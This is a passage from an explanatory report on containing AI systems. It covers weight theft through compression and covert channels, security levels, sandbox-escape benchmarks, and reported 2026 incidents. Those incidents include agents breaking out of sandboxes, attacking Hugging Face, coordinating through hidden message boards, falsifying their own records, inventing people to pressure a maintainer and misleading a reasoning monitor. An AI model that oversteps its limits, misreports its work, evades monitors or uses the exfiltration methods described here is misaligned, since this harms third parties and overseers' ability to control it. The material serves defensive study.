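The 1,000-word message gets through the same channel in under a minute. Slow channels therefore protect weights well and ideas badly.

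A thief can reduce the first figure by compressing the weights. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about 1.15 bits per parameter, which they describe as 16-fold compression. After the repair, its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test was 1.6% lower than before compression. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the amount used in the original training.

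At 16-fold compression, the terabyte would take about 16 years to send instead of 250. Brown and colleagues also suggest that 160-fold compression might be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters, which would cut the time to about 19 months. This figure is much less certain because it comes from measuring how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not from testing a repaired model.

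The calculation also assumes a single channel. If 10,000 machines could each leak 1,000 bits per second to a different receiver, the uncompressed terabyte would leak in about nine days. A limit on outgoing data has to cover the whole boundary around the weights, because the small amounts allowed from each machine could add up to a great deal.

Some very small secrets are worth as much as the weights. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key to decrypt it. A typical key has 256 bits, which could be sent in about a quarter of a second at 1,000 bits per second, and even the heat channel could send it in 32 hours. Thiergart and colleagues want the processors to store keys in a separate component that the rest of the computer cannot read.

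Research ideas also take up little data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, identifies 44 ways attackers could obtain the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. Slowing outgoing data would give little protection against most of the 44 methods.

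The small pieces of data most important to keep inside an AI box may be messages from the AI itself. A thousand words are enough for a password, instructions to an accomplice or a persuasive letter. Limiting the rate of outgoing data can make it very hard for an AI to copy itself elsewhere, but it does little to stop the AI from influencing people.

### Limiting what a public service sends out

A connected data centre can send data far faster than the covert channels can. At a billion bits per second, sending a terabyte takes a little over two hours, so a developer who cannot use an air gap has good reason to set a much lower limit.

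Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, they restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, an attempt to copy them should cause unusual traffic, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and expected to lower the limits until even an attacker with extensive access to its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. In doing this work, the company also had to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

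A popular service cannot set a very low limit on its total outgoing data. If ten million people each receive ten pages of 500 words a day, the service sends out about 2.4 trillion bits daily, or a terabyte of text every three or four days. A thief who could hide data in that legitimate traffic would not need to exceed the limit.

Brown and colleagues model this kind of theft. The thief has already broken into the serving system, hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies, and collects them through fake customer accounts. The number of days this takes is

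T = M / (c × E × N × s)

where M is the size of the weights in bits, c is how many times smaller compression makes them, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of the output that can hide stolen data.

Suppose the thief has 10,000 accounts and can hide data from a one-terabyte model in 1% of the output. In the first case, each account receives ten pages of text a day. In the second, each account also receives a daily one-megabyte picture and half an hour of speech at 64,000 bits per second.

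| Output | Without compression | With 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | About 900 years | 57 years |
| Text, picture and speech | About 650 days | 41 days |

Limiting a model to text improves security whether or not the model has a body, because text is compact and leaves much less room for hidden data than pictures or sound do.

A longer theft gives the developer more chances to notice it. If the chance of detection each day is p, a theft that lasts T days goes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a theft that lasts 650 days succeeds about once in 700 attempts, but one that lasts 41 days succeeds about two times in three. The real daily chance is unknown and probably changes as the theft continues. The model also assumes that the thief has no accomplice inside who could use a USB drive, which would be the simplest method.

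Developers can make hidden messages harder to send. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether replies are ones the model would have produced, which leaves a thief less freedom to alter them. It also recommends that the serving system send a message only in answer to an incoming request, so that a planted program cannot start sending data by itself. Brown and colleagues favour a hidden watermark in the weights because it takes few resources and is fairly hard to remove. A watermark helps an owner identify a stolen copy, but only after the theft.

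### Security levels for model weights

Developers and governments often use a scale from a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, to describe how well model weights are protected. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
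| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of those states |

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments because RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. However, Anthropic had written in August that attacks by states using previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its safeguards, and that no leading developer could withstand them. The exact level is uncertain, but both the reported assessments and Anthropic's own account indicate that a determined state could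 overcome the company's security.

The standard by Thiergart and colleagues is a plan for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They assume an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The plan focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and new processors. Current AI processors do not meet its requirements, partly because their makers do not claim to protect them from physical attack.

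The enclave's hardware would limit outgoing data, so that someone who took over its software could not raise the limit. The draft does not yet say how low the limit should be. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the useful output, and calls for other controls if they are not.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company whose AI does much of its research. The model would run inside the enclave, while the experiments it designed would run on confined machines outside the enclave but still within the isolated network. To save bandwidth, they suggest sending out only high-level plans, which less capable models could then carry out. This is a sensible way to protect the weights, but a misaligned model could cause a lot of harm with a short plan. They write that many defences against spies would also work against a misaligned AI, and they leave measures designed specifically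 for such an AI to later versions of the draft.

### Government requirements

The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to draw up physical and cybersecurity requirements for companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon. The strictest tier must protect AI about as well as national security systems, the government's own most sensitive computers, are protected. The requirements cover model weights as well as smaller secrets, such as training methods and source code. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the National Security Agency to publish guidance on protecting AI from theft by other states. Neither provision explicitly requires an air gap, and Section 1513 applies only to companies with Pentagon contracts.

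Bills introduced in 2026 would go further. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would count unauthorised access to a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody was harmed.

Some US government agencies can already train and run NVIDIA's open models on air-gapped systems, through a service described in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026). The air gap protects the agencies' data and the versions of the models they train on those data. It cannot stop the original models from spreading, because anyone can download their weights.

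### The comparison with biology laboratories

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies sort AI systems into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. It models these levels on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes. At the highest level, staff either wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle microbes only inside sealed cabinets. Filters clean the air that leaves the building, and staff sterilise all waste.

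Even good barriers can fail where nobody is checking. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease infected farms near a high-security laboratory site at Pirbright in England. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from damaged drains into the soil, and that construction vehicles had then carried contaminated mud off the site. The drains were part of the containment system, but their owners had not kept them in repair.

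In biology, too, a small amount of information can be dangerous. A laboratory can contain a virus and still publish an article that helps someone else make it. In 2011, US government advisers asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Containing the virus would not stop the information from spreading, so the advisers had to judge what the articles said. A boxed AI's operators have to judge its answers in the same way, but much more often.

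### What isolation costs

Isolated computers do not receive automatic software updates. Staff have to check each update and carry it in by hand, and known flaws stay unfixed until they do. If they rush the check, they may bring in malware like Stuxnet.

Isolation also makes ordinary work slower. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, a technician replacing a broken part needs an escort with the highest clearance, and staff must record everything the technician does. Researchers cannot write and try out code inside the enclave, because every program needs testing and a digital signature first. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

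AI developers constantly need text, code and other data from outside, and any of it could contain hidden instructions or material designed to corrupt a model. The draft standard would hold all incoming data in a separate area until automatic checks clear it, with people reviewing doubtful cases. According to the draft itself, no existing method reliably catches a skilled attacker's material. An air gap can therefore slow research without fully protecting the model from incoming data.

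The limit on outgoing data makes it especially difficult to train a model across several sites. The sites normally exchange huge amounts of data over fast connections, but this design allows transfers above the limit only on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange of drives a day, but they call the idea speculative and say such training may be impossible.

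The biggest drawback of the SL5 network is that a company can't use it to sell access to its model. The network has no public-facing parts because its designers expect more of the most advanced models' value to come from internal research. To serve customers, the company would have to keep another copy of the weights on machines that can send text to the internet. A thief could try to steal that copy instead of the one in the bunker.

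## Tests of whether models leave a sandbox

Air gaps and limits on outgoing data mainly protect a model's weights, whereas a sandbox confines the commands the model runs. A model may stay in its sandbox because it cannot get out, or because it does not try even though it could.

Researchers test a model's ability to leave a sandbox by telling it to escape. They test its inclination to leave separately, by giving it an ordinary task in a sandbox that is easy to leave and watching what it does. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) makes a similar distinction between outer protections, which come from the design of the environment, and inner protections, which come from the model's alignment.

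### A model told to escape

The best-known escape took place in a test of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced this model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an early version worked in a sandbox that could reach only a few online services. A simulated user told it to escape and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model gained general internet access and emailed the researcher.

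So far the model had done what the simulated user asked. It then posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites without being asked. The test was of what the model could do, but it also showed something about what the model was inclined to do.

In a footnote, Anthropic explains that the sandbox computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights. The model did not show that it could access its weights or any of the company's internal systems, so Anthropic could still shut it down. The posts were still harmful because they made a working attack available to anyone who found them.

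Early versions also crossed boundaries when nobody had told them to escape. In several cases they searched for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and sometimes found them. Occasionally they did this after a warning not to work around an obstacle. All the severe incidents involved versions that had not yet received some of Anthropic's most effective training.

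Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very good at escaping sandboxes through known flaws and configuration mistakes, but it found no new flaw in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. The testers regarded these results as a minimum estimate of its ability, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

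### Sandboxes with planted weaknesses

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models succeed in escaping a sandbox, which a single escape cannot show. It used a set of 18 tasks called SandboxEscapeBench. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

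The benchmark tests containers, the most common kind of sandbox for coding agents. A container separates a program's files and processes from the rest of the computer but shares the core of the operating system with it. In each task, the researchers gave the container a known weakness, such as a careless setting or an old flaw in the operating system. They told the model to escape and read a file outside the container, but didn't tell it which weakness to look for. The container ran inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, so a model that escaped the container was still confined to the virtual machine.

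In the first round, the largest models usually succeeded at tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle difficulty level, and no model solved a task at the two hardest levels. Across all tasks, these two models each escaped in about half of their attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18%. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

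Within two months, Marchand and colleagues updated the paper because Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. They had let it process 40 times as much text per attempt, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model. It still failed 14 attempts, and each time the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model had broken it during the attack. The researchers counted these crashes as failures because in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the model from running more commands.

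Even a test of ability depends partly on whether the model tries. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also gave up early in 92% of its failed attempts, and often wrote that it lacked authorisation. A low score can therefore understate a model's ability. A misaligned model might also fail on purpose.

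Models also found four ways out that the designers had not intended. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* points out that this happened even though a security-conscious team had built the test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* argues that a test environment must be more secure than whatever the model is supposed to attack, because otherwise breaking the test may be easier than doing the task. OpenAI's o1 broke a test this way during a 2024 security exercise, when it found a badly configured control system on the testers' machine and used it to read protected files.

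Marchand and colleagues advise developers not to rely on an ordinary container alone. They cite guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it for extra protection.

Few other benchmarks cover this topic. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only six papers on escape and related attacks. One describes SandboxEval, which checks whether the software used for safety tests lets a model's code leak data, change files or reach the network. Another describes RedCode, which has more than 4,000 cases and tests whether agents will write or run risky code. The agents refused to run dangerous operating-system commands more readily than code with subtle bugs.

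### A network with no planted way in

SandboxEscapeBench uses only weaknesses that security researchers already know about. The AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

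The first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, Mythos Preview, did so only in April. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test therefore does not show that they could have broken in with less access, or while security staff were trying to stop them.

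A well-configured sandbox also contains far fewer programs and accounts to attack than a company network does, so success on Zero Energy does not prove that either model could escape from a sandbox. But it does make Mythos Preview's failure to find a new flaw in April less reassuring, because both Astra models did original security research during the test, which a model would need to do to escape from a sandbox with no known weaknesses.

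Developers can strengthen their sandboxes by telling models to try to escape. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now does this with its virtual machines before it releases a model, so that it can repair any weaknesses the model finds.

### How Siren tests inclination

Anthropic built Siren to test what a model would do if it came across a way out during ordinary work, which none of the tests above was designed to show. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), published in November, reports the results.

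Siren has 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes, which include containers and virtual machines. In each scenario, the model gets a routine job in software development or operations. Each scenario also places bait just outside the sandbox, such as a file, a password or a simulated internet service that would help with the job. The model has no instruction to leave and no permission to use anything outside. Many scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure.

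Different combinations of these elements produced more than 1,700 scenarios, and every model faced the same ones. The weakened sandboxes ran inside a hardened outer sandbox, so a model that got out could not affect any real system. Anthropic tested six of its models without the safeguards it adds to its products.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, explains that Siren has three measures:

- **Reaching outside** means that the model accesses something outside the sandbox, or tries to.
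- **Outside use** means that it actually uses something from outside.
- **Misaligned use** means that it does so in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow.

Suppose a model has to repair a database and finds a file outside its sandbox that holds an administrator's password. Opening the file counts as reaching outside, and logging in with the password counts as outside use. The login is also misaligned use if nothing in the task could reasonably be taken as permission for it.

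### Older and newer models

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, gives the results for each group of models:

| Model | Misaligned use |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% of scenarios |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 | 0.6% to 1.6% |

In 1,700 scenarios, these rates would mean about 440 cases for Mythos 5 and between 10 and 27 for each of the four newest models. In a separate test with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with about 5% for Sonnet 5.5 and just over 3% for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

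The four newest models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of the Siren scenarios. They usually looked or tried to look, and then did nothing that clearly broke the rules. This is a big improvement in behaviour, but the sandbox had failed. If it had contained something dangerous, such as a program that spreads by itself, an opening to the outside could have been enough to cause harm. Misaligned use is the better measure of whether a model can be trusted with an imperfect sandbox, while reaching outside is the better measure of whether it will stay inside.

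Anthropic's researchers think training examples about respecting boundaries may have helped the newer models do better, but they have not ruled out other causes. It is therefore hard to predict whether the improvement will last in later models.

### Telling the model where the boundary is

Anthropic also changed the instructions and tools to see what would keep models inside the sandbox. Some of the effects below are in percentage points and others are relative. For example, if a model's chance of reaching outside falls from 30% to 10%, that is a fall of 20 percentage points, or 67% in relative terms.

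| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | Fell by at most 6 points |
| Remove text that gave the model broad authority or told it to search thoroughly | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
| Give the model a tool for reporting weaknesses | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules | Became 68% to 96% less likely |

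One of the six rules told the model to stop and say so if the task needed something it had not received. With the rules in place, the four newest models reached outside the sandbox in at most about 2% of scenarios.

Deadlines had little effect, which suggests that pressure was not the main cause. Models often seem to have treated a broad instruction as permission. Similarly, a contractor told to "do whatever it takes to find the leak" might go into the neighbour's cellar, but probably would not if told to stay on the property. But misunderstanding cannot explain all of Mythos 5's behaviour, because misaligned use excludes anything that a reasonable reading of the task would permit.

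The reporting tool gives the model an alternative to using the weakness or abandoning the task. Anthropic also tested "auto mode", a feature of many of its products that checks an agent's actions before they run. When it combined the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode, the models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models.

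Clear rules work only on a model that follows them, and a box is supposed to provide protection when the model does not, so Faisal goes too far in concluding that rules "do more than any wall". Anthropic itself warns that these measures cannot replace correct configuration and repairs to the sandbox. However, stating the rules takes almost no effort and prevents a lot of trouble from models that are willing to obey. It also makes the remaining violations easier to interpret, because they cannot be blamed on unclear instructions.

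### From test rates to real use

Siren's rates do not predict how often models misuse outside material in real work, because every scenario has both a weak sandbox and something tempting outside. A rough estimate of the real frequency would be

f = s × m

where s is the share of real tasks in which the model could find a way out and something useful beyond it, and m is how often it would then misuse what it found. Siren measures only m, and under unusually tempting conditions.

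Suppose a model finds an opening in its sandbox in one task in 10,000 (s) and misuses it 1% of the time (m). It would then misuse an opening once in a million tasks, or ten times a day in a service that handles ten million tasks daily. A model that is better at hacking finds openings in more sandboxes, so s rises with ability. Between Mythos 5 and the newest models, m fell by a factor of at least 16, but a sixteenfold rise in s would cancel that out.

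Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of past runs, mostly from tests and training, which found four unplanned breaches of real systems and nothing else as serious. That rate is very low, but it cannot be compared directly with Siren's because most of those runs probably offered no way out.

The zeros from the combined measures also do not rule out misuse. A model that misused nothing in 1,700 independent scenarios could have a true misuse rate as high as about one in 570, at the 95% confidence level. Siren's scenarios are not independent because they reuse the same 26 sandboxes, so a new type of sandbox could produce a different result.

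Anthropic designed and ran the test, using only its own models. It had a commercial interest in the results, although it published unflattering figures for Mythos 5. Models from other developers may behave differently because each company has its own training methods.

The hardest possibility to rule out is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) reports Anthropic's caution that this could explain some of the newer models' restraint. An agent can learn a lot about its situation from inside a sandbox. Researchers at the AI Security Institute blocked almost all outside network access for an agent called OpenClaw and told it to find out how and why they were running it. It identified the institute by name, worked out the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. A model in Siren isn't told to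 investigate its situation, but if it noticed the test, it could leave the bait alone and behave differently in real use.

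## Real containment failures in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had attacked real people or companies over the internet during their cybersecurity tests. The testers had turned off safeguards that come with the public versions of the models. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic's models had an unintended internet connection, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

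### The barrier at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret text called a flag. They ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone. But they needed software packages, the ready-made code used in most programs, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach an internal service called Artifactory, which downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it wanted to avoid connecting the sandboxes directly to public package sites.

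The box had only one small opening, but it led to a machine that was online and served every agent. This put at risk Babcock and colleagues' container requirements about unintended outputs and communication between experiments.

### Warnings from May to July

The trouble started during training on May 8, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which its sandbox blocked. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make the package service fetch the files, failed, and left behind a file of its own. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added more, turning the service into a message board. This was a covert channel in Lampson's sense, and the agents reading the notes could understand them easily because they were much like the agents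 writing them.

By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and a way into the network. The staff on call decided that the run did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

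It continued for another week, until the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed on July 4. Responders discovered only then that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, removed a shared password and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents were back on the internet, and later that day they started a new message board.

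OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June, so the company had the information it needed to keep the tests closed. That information did not reach the people who reopened them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their test. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package service and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. They used these credentials in combination with flaws in the company's own systems.

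Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to add that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

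Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, contacted the FBI, and announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. The next day, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice the July escape, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost a week.

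OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 21. A day earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR (the evaluation organisation formerly called ARC Evals) and one from the safety research group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI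 had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Many of the agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

According to the outside researchers, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had at first said that they did it to steal the answers. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed without the attack.

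Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful faking, all of it on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors read.

Some agents recognised that they were out of bounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as permission to continue. Other agents called the attack unethical and left. In this case one agent persuaded another, whereas in the classic box the AI has to persuade a human gatekeeper.

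Impossible tasks only partly explain the attack. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards during training for breaking out of a task's limits, and that such probing became more common as training went on.

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Each was so long that they relied heavily on AI tools, which often made mistakes. They looked mostly at the week of July 7 to 13, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. Their figures are therefore rough, but OpenAI's own investigation supports the main points.

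### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents within two days. The company found a fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. All four occurred in tests built by one outside partner, Irregular.

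Each model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were online, so the models did not have to break any security controls to get out.

| Model | What it did | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
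| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of real data | Recognised this and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually accepted this and stopped |

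Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest case, which dates from January. The two organisations it had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions either. Automatic checks on the public site where Mythos 5 had published its package responded fastest, removing the package after about an hour.

Anthropic has changed its mind about these incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Besides the open connection, it now blames two kinds of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

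The evidence for this reading is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then argued that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the run and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to judge it real.

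In similar experiments, the research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop looks less reassuring. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them, but one that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's explanations can therefore be misled like a human gatekeeper, even when those explanations are not addressed to it.

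### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI ran its agents in virtual machines separated from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two versions of a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

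In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, apparently as a roundabout way of solving its task. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the model researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to press for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the change.

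This was close to a real AI-box game. One person could let something through, and an AI used text to try to change their mind. It was harder than Yudkowsky's version in some ways, because the maintainer had not agreed to play and the AI could use tricks. The maintainer still refused, but one refusal is weak evidence of how often others would. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance separated failure from success.

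One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This created something like OpenAI's message board on the open internet.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the task look impossible unless the model went beyond the intended scope. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

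AISI and Anthropic both later studied the model in simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar problems in models from other companies. According to AISI (2026), telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. These replays are strong evidence that the model had not simply misunderstood where it was.

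Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays but more often wrote that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or suspicion of a test explains the improvement. Siren's results do not settle that question either.

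### Meta, Google and Alibaba

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. Meta had connected its test to the internet by accident.

In an earlier case, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported around the start of the year that during training, an agent called ROME had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks required neither. The company learned of the activity from a firewall alert.

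### Comparing the causes

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended box | Sandbox that could reach only internal services | Simulated network with no internet | Sandbox with open internet access |
| Way out | Unknown flaws in a shared service | A connection left open by mistake | None needed |
| Time before the tester noticed | 11 days after the July escape | Up to about seven months | Three days |
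| Known harm | Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere | Break-ins at several organisations | None found |

Only OpenAI's case shows models defeating a barrier that worked as its builders intended. It supports Vinge's old worry about confinement, even though the models were not superintelligent. The weak point was the package service, which the sandboxes could reach only because agents can do little programming without packages.

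Anthropic's incidents don't show how strong a working barrier would be, because none was in place. Someone could have found the open connection by checking before the tests began. AISI misjudged the risk of internet access. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

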